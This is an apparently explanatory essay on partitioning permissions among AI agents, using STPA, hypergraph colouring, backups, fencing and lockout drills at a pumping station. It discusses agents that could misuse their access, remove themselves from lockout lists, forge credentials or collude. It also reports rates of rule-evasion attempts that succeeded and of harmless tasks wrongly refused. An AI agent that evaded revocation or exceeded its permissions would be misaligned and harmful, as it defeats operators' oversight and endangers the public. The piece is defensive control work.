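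Safety engineers can use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for the first two steps. In the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), the analyst first lists losses, which are outcomes the people affected would find unacceptable, such as an injury or a failed mission. The analyst then lists hazards, which are system states that lead to a loss under the worst outside conditions. At a nuclear plant, for example, the escape of radioactive material is a hazard that engineers can control, while the wind is an outside condition that they can't. The handbook suggests listing at most about seven to ten hazards.

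Next, the analyst draws a diagram of who gives commands to whom and what information comes back. The diagram alone may show that a controller lacks the readings it needs. The analyst then considers four ways each command could be unsafe. The table applies these to the pumping station's command for setting the pump speed.

| How the command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give it | The tower is nearly empty and nobody starts the pumps |
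| The controller gives it | The pumps go to full speed while the outlet valve is shut |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The pumps speed up before the valve opens |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The pumps keep running after the tower is full |

The handbook says these four types cover every case. Each entry has to state the circumstances, because a command such as starting a pump isn't dangerous in itself. The analyst also lists commands that an existing safeguard should make harmless, since the safeguard might fail.

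STPA suits this problem because it identifies accidents that can happen without any component malfunctioning. At the pumping station, the pumps, the valve and the configuration job could all work perfectly and still burst a pipe. STPA also identifies harm caused by a failure to act, as in the table's first row. Splitting authority can't prevent that kind of harm and may make it more likely, so the analyst needs to list the duties that some compartment must always be able to carry out, as well as the combinations of authority that no single compartment should hold.

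Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, adapted STPA to an AI agent that resolves calendar conflicts. In their example, the agent moves a work meeting to make room for the user's medical appointment, then emails colleagues and reveals what the appointment is for. They listed what the user and the colleagues valued, turned each value into a possible loss, and wrote rules that software outside the agent could enforce. One rule keeps details out of an email if its recipient shouldn't see them. Another requires an email to every attendee after each change, which guards against the agent failing to notify someone.

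Without the rules, Alloy, a program that tries every sequence of steps up to a fixed length, quickly found a leak. With the rules, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. The model was small, with three tools, and depended on private data being labeled correctly, so this is only an early demonstration.

STPA can give different results depending on who does the analysis. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used it to study a coding agent inside a typical AI company in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, and they warn that other analysts would plausibly have found different hazards. A company could have two groups do the analysis separately and combine their lists. Any extra hazards are worth the time to examine because a missed one leaves a gap in the partition.

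### From commands to permissions

The analyst next has to find out which permissions allow each harmful command. Large cloud companies publish part of this information. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) analyses tables from Microsoft and Google that list which operations each permission allows. The tables include 919 permissions for Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's business services.

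Xu found that a task often has no single smallest set of permissions. About 30 to 33 percent of the Microsoft tasks had at least two sufficient sets that could not be reduced, each allowing operations that the other did not. The same was true of 3.2 percent of similar Google tasks. Xu generated the tasks from the tables, so real agents may meet the problem more or less often.

For example, an agent can read the details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service, with either of two permissions. One allows 286 operations, some of which change data, across 10 services. The other is read-only but allows 565 operations across 27 services. A designer can use the list of losses to decide which is safer. A compartment that must never alter records should get the read-only permission, while one that must never see another department's files may be safer with the permission that covers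 fewer services.

Counting operations can mislead, because Xu's tables show only what a permission allows directly. In another example, an agent has to create permission grants in Microsoft Graph, using either a permission that reaches 355 endpoints (addresses to which a program sends requests) or one that reaches 11. Both let the agent create further grants, so the narrower permission's closure may be almost as large as the broader one's.

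Once the map includes these indirect routes, the analyst can compute the minimal dangerous sets. At the pumping station, causing an unnoticed burst requires authority over the pumps (p1), the valve (p2), and either the alarm limits (p3) or the configuration file (p4). Causing permanent data loss requires authority over the live database (p7) and either backup credentials (p5) or backup deletion (p6).

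### A partition for the pumping station

The company could divide these permissions between two AI agents and let both read the sensors (p8).

| Compartment | Permissions | Missing for an unnoticed burst | Missing for permanent data loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | p1, p3, p4, p7 | p2 | p5 and p6 |
| B | p2, p5, p6 | p1 | p7 |

The station's two rules add no permissions to either compartment. A can use p4 to obtain p3 and B can use p5 to obtain p6, but each already holds the permission it would gain. Neither closure contains a minimal dangerous set.

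Suppose an engineer later finds it convenient for the configuration job to set valve positions as well as alarm limits. Nobody touches A's account, but p4 now yields p2 as well as p3, so

Cl(A) = {p1, p2, p3, p4, p7, p8}.

A can now burst a pipe without anyone noticing. It needs only p1 and p4, because editing the file both closes the valve and raises the alarm limits. The minimal dangerous sets for a burst are now {p1, p4} and {p1, p2, p3}.

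Moving p4 to B repairs the partition. A then holds p1, p3 and p7, and no rule adds to that set. B holds p2, p4, p5 and p6, and its closure adds p3. B can close the valve and raise the alarm limits, but it can't speed up the pumps or delete the live database. The company could instead repair the original partition by making the job ignore valve positions.

The partition protects only against the losses on the list. Suppose the company forgot to list an overflow, which A could cause by raising the alarm limits and running the pumps too long. A float switch outside both compartments would prevent the overflow. Without one, the company would have to move p3 to B too, leaving A with p1 and p7.

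### Assignment as a colouring problem

Mathematicians call this kind of assignment hypergraph colouring. Each permission is a point, each minimal dangerous set is a group of points, and each compartment is a colour. The task is to colour the points so that every group has at least two colours.

There are 64 ways to split the station's seven permissions other than p8 between two interchangeable compartments. Ten of them separate every dangerous set under the original rules. After the change to the configuration job, six do. If the company adds overflow to the list and has no float switch, only four remain.

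The problem is easy if every dangerous set is a pair and there are two compartments, A and B. The analyst puts one permission in A, every permission that is dangerous with it in B, every permission that is dangerous with those in A, and so on. If a permission would have to go in both, two compartments are not enough. For example, if any two of three permissions are dangerous together, the three permissions need three compartments.

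Larger sets make the problem much harder. As *Simplified inpproximability of hypergraph coloring via t-agreeing families* (2019) notes, deciding whether two colours are enough is then NP-hard. Approximation doesn't help much either. If the analyst tosses a coin for each permission, a dangerous set with k members ends up in one compartment with probability

2 × (1/2)ᵏ = 2¹⁻ᵏ,

which is one in eight for sets of four. Bhattiprolu and Guruswami (2015), in *Approximate Hypergraph Coloring under Low-discrepancy and Related Promises*, note that guaranteeing a smaller share of undivided sets is NP-hard even if a perfect division exists. One undivided set is enough for a disaster, so an approximate answer of this kind is of little use for safety.

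Allowing a few extra compartments does not make the worst cases easy. *Hardness of Coloring 2-Colorable 3-Uniform Hypergraphs* (2026) proves this for sets of three permissions that two compartments could separate. Finding a valid division remains hard even if the number of compartments may grow with the eighth root of the logarithm of the number of permissions. The allowed number of compartments grows so slowly that the theorem has little bearing on systems of practical size.

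In practice, an analyst can give the problem to a general-purpose solver. Let xᵢ be true if permission pᵢ belongs to A and false if it belongs to B. The set {p1, p2, p3} then becomes

(x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or not x₂ or not x₃).

The expression is false exactly when all three permissions are in the same compartment. A satisfiability solver looks for values that make every such expression true. An integer program can also account for costs, and according to Xu, MiniScope uses one to choose among sufficient sets of permissions. Xu's own exact search for minimal sets solved every task within its limit, which suggests that real permission tables are often easier than the worst case.

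A valid colouring can still leave necessary work undone. In *The Authorization Policy Existence Problem*, Bergé, Crampton and Gutin (2016) look for assignments that satisfy security constraints and still let users perform their duties. If no assignment satisfies everything, *Valued Authorization Policy Existence Problem* (2021) weights each violation and looks for the assignment with the lowest total. The general problem is intractable, but efficient methods exist for restricted kinds of constraint when one quantity in the problem is small. A company should never let the solver violate the constraint on a dangerous set that could kill someone, however low the total.

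If no assignment is safe, the company can add a compartment, split a broad permission, give one permission to a person, or install a physical safeguard. A permission that is dangerous by itself can't go to any AI compartment without such a safeguard.

Where several assignments are safe, the company can choose the one that best fits the work. AWS's *REL10-BP03 Use bulkhead architectures* advises dividing a service into parts that rarely need to interact. One of the pumping station's six remaining assignments gives p1, p2 and p7 to A and the rest to B. This lets one agent coordinate the pumps and the valve, and it prevents an unnoticed overflow. However, A could burst a pipe by itself, though the alarm would sound.

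### Keeping recovery and revocation out of reach

The colouring allows B to hold p5 and p6, but those permissions give an AI agent control over the backups. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends a stricter rule, that no credential an agent can use should be able to delete, rewrite or replace recovery data or shorten how long the system keeps it. The agent can still use a read-only monitor to check when the latest backup succeeded.

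The pumping station could let B delete recent backups, but it would keep another copy under an account that only a person can use. That copy has to lie outside both agents' closures. If someone makes a new copy every week, the two agents together could destroy at most about a week of records.

The means of revoking authority need the same protection. They include the identity system's administrator account, the switch beside the pump and the software that enforces the lockout levels. An agent that can edit the list of levels might remove its own account from that list.

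Jarmak also describes a technique called fencing, which makes revocation take effect at the resource itself. Each assignment of work has a number, and the resource accepts changes only from the holder of the current number. Suppose the pump controller accepts commands numbered 7. A lockout raises the number to 8, and the controller refuses the old agent's commands even if the agent's token is still valid elsewhere. Jarmak proposes this for programs that haven't detected that they have lost their authority. To stop a hostile agent, the number has to be part of a credential that the agent can't forge or renew.

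### Lockout levels and drills

Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed their AI company from public documents, including real companies' safety policies. These documents named someone who could extend the use of a model but nobody who could restrict it, and they left it unclear who could pause the system. Carlucci and colleagues stress that companies may have assigned these powers without publishing them. Even so, a lockout is likely to be slow if staff first have to find out who has the authority to order it.

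A lockout level is a prepared list of permissions to revoke. Each level has a person authorized to order it and a replacement for any work it would stop. The table gives possible levels for the repaired partition.

| Level | When to use it | What the agents keep | Who does the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Something looks wrong, and the cause is unknown | A keeps p1, B keeps p2, and both keep p8 | Staff manage alarms, settings and data |
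| 2 | The evidence points to one agent | The other agent keeps what it has at level 1 | A simple backup controller or a person takes over the suspect agent's actuator |
| 3 | Both agents are suspect, or nobody can tell which one is | Nothing | The backup controller and staff run the station |

Level 1 revokes p3, p4, p5, p6 and p7, which leaves no minimal dangerous set even if the agents combine their permissions. The water keeps flowing, and the agents need no new instructions. Together they could still burst a pipe while the alarm sounds, so somebody must be ready to respond. Staff must also undo anything harmful the agents have already started.

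A drill should test both what the lockout blocks and what it still allows. Jarmak recommends trying a forbidden change with the agent's ordinary credential and checking that the system rejects it. The tester then uses a temporary credential to make one approved change and checks that similar destructive changes still fail. For level 1, the tester should confirm that A can adjust the pumps but can't change the alarm limits or delete the database.

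Reviewing a partition's design is a poor substitute for testing it. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, 313 test cases revealed four faults in the system that design reviews had missed. One fault let an agent get a program approved and then replace it with another before running it. Another let an agent reuse an old approval.

Completing a task doesn't show that an agent acted safely. Jarmak cites an experiment with 6,560 agent runs on tasks that contained planted risks. In 66 percent of the runs, the agent finished the task and triggered a warning sign of unsafe behaviour. A drill therefore has to record which commands the system refused, as well as whether the water kept flowing.

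It should also measure how long each step takes. If the pumps stop during the day, the tower in the earlier example reaches its lowest acceptable water level in two hours. Suppose a level 3 drill takes 10 minutes to authorise and 15 minutes to take full effect, and an operator then needs 50 minutes to reach the station. That leaves 45 minutes to start the pumps by hand if the backup controller fails. If the operator lives two hours away, level 3 is not usable without a more reliable backup.

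### Checking again after each change

The change to the configuration job shows why someone should recompute every closure when a program changes, even if the accounts stay the same. New tools, new credentials, changed roles and new message channels need the same check. A new model doesn't change the permissions, but it may find routes that the old one missed, so the company should repeat the drills.

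Small exceptions can also accumulate. Carlucci and colleagues describe how a company might grant extra permissions to meet deadlines, remove alerts that seem useless and leave review rules unchanged while the agent does more work. Each decision may be reasonable, but together they weaken several safeguards. Carlucci and colleagues predict this from the structure of such companies and did not observe it. They recommend tracking the number and age of exceptions. A simple precaution is to give each exception an expiry date.

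Rechecking need not be expensive. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* sets out a seven-step procedure and repeats only the last three steps when permissions, resources or approval rules change. With n agents that each hold up to m permissions, its direct method compares at most

n(n − 1)m²

pairs. For 20 agents with 50 permissions each, that is 950,000 pairs, which a computer can compare quickly. The harder task is making sure that somebody reports the change.

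### What a partition costs

Dividing authority slows work that crosses a boundary. In the original partition, A has to ask B to open the valve before A speeds up the pumps. If B is busy or misunderstands the request, the town may wait for water. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) notes that specialist agents have shorter lists of tools, but handing work between them requires extra model sessions and messages. It proposes a single agent that loads one role at a time. This saves messages, but the agent's closure has to include every role it can load, unless other software prevents dangerous combinations.

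Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, likewise warn that splitting a task too finely creates unnecessary coordination, and that tighter containment reduces what an agent can do. They suggest giving an agent the tightest limits that still let it finish its job. That is sensible for one agent, but at the pumping station A and B could each have such limits and still work badly together.

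Agents may also make poor decisions if they see only part of the situation. Jarmak cites an account of a year of agent deployments inside one company, in which agents with very narrow permissions reasoned from incomplete information, while agents with broad permissions turned small mistakes into large failures. Jarmak recommends deciding separately what an agent may read and what it may change. This is why both agents at the pumping station can read the sensors. Wide read access is riskier when the data is private, because the agent may reveal anything it can read.

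Every connection between compartments also needs protection, and the number of possible connections grows from one with two agents to 45 with ten. Shared logs can also lose records. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, two programs writing to the same log at once lost 9.7 percent of the records, and eight lost 31.3 percent. An investigator who relied on that log after an incident could easily miss the command that caused it.

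The same paper gives one of the few direct measurements of how much separation interferes with harmless work. Its system has separate parts to propose actions, approve them, carry them out and audit the results. Compared with letting the agent act directly, the system cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 98.3 to 7.7 percent, but it refused 11.1 percent of harmless tasks. Much of the protection came from running actions inside an operating-system sandbox. Without the sandbox, 30.8 percent of attacks succeeded. The system's inventor also built the test, so the results may be worse on other tests.

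A model given only written safety instructions did better on harmless work. In a separate sample, Claude Opus 5 failed to allow 3.3 percent of harmless tasks but permitted 89.8 percent of attempts to get around the rules. Subtracting one percentage from another would be misleading because the samples differ, but there is still a clear trade-off between allowing harmless work and stopping attempts to get around the rules.

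Staff may respond to frequent refusals by sharing a broad credential or approving everything. To avoid this, Jarmak recommends one approval for a meaningful plan instead of one for each small command. For example, an operator could approve a fixed sequence of valve and pump settings for an hour, but still approve every database deletion separately.

Jarmak's evidence for these containment practices comes from incident reports and accounts by single organisations, with no controlled comparison, so it shows that the problems occur but not how often. Surapani and colleagues write that researchers have no agreed way to judge least-privilege systems, and suggest measuring wrong refusals, delay and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks. A company can collect these figures during a trial and adjust the boundaries before staff start working around them.

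### The likeliest fault or the worst controller

How much separation is justified depends on how badly the company assumes an agent might behave. The most likely fault at the pumping station is probably something ordinary, such as a stuck level sensor. Dividing permissions does little about this, because both agents read the same faulty value. A second sensor is cheap and may prevent more trouble in a typical year than any partition.

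Designing for the worst-behaved controller means assuming that an agent may use anything in its closure at the worst possible moment, as STPA does for unsafe commands. This assumption also changes which sets count as dangerous. After the repair, B can close the valve and raise the alarm limits but can't speed up the pumps. If A often runs the pumps at full speed for good reasons, B can wait until A does so, and permission to edit the configuration file would then be enough by itself to cause an unnoticed burst.

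No colouring can fix that. The company could return to the original partition and make the job ignore valve positions, which would stop B from changing the alarm limits. But if B sometimes closes the valve for maintenance, A could raise the limits and then speed up the pumps. A hard-wired interlock that slows the pumps whenever the valve closes would cover both cases.

| Assumption | What the station needs | Main cost |
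|---|---|---|
| A sensor may stick | A second, independent sensor | Buying and maintaining it |
| One agent may do anything in its closure | The partition and the interlock | Slower coordination and some wrong refusals |
| Both agents may misbehave together | Physical safeguards and backups that neither agent can affect | More equipment and staff, and occasional unnecessary stops |

A rough calculation can help with the choice. Suppose the partition costs the company $20,000 a year in delays and maintenance, and an unnoticed burst would cost $4 million. If the partition prevents every such burst, it pays for itself when the yearly chance of one would otherwise exceed

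20,000 / 4,000,000 = 0.5 percent.

That chance is hard to estimate. Engineers have long records of stuck sensors, but Carlucci and colleagues decline to estimate how likely their hazards are, because the necessary data isn't public. Past frequency is also a poor guide to deliberate misuse.

The worst case is therefore the better basis for designing against harms that nobody could undo, such as deaths or the loss of the only copy of the data. For recoverable harms, a company can reasonably design for likely faults and accept some risk from unusual ones. Similarly, AWS recommends spreading a service across several zones for reliability, but warns that spreading it across several regions adds a lot of complexity and is usually unnecessary.
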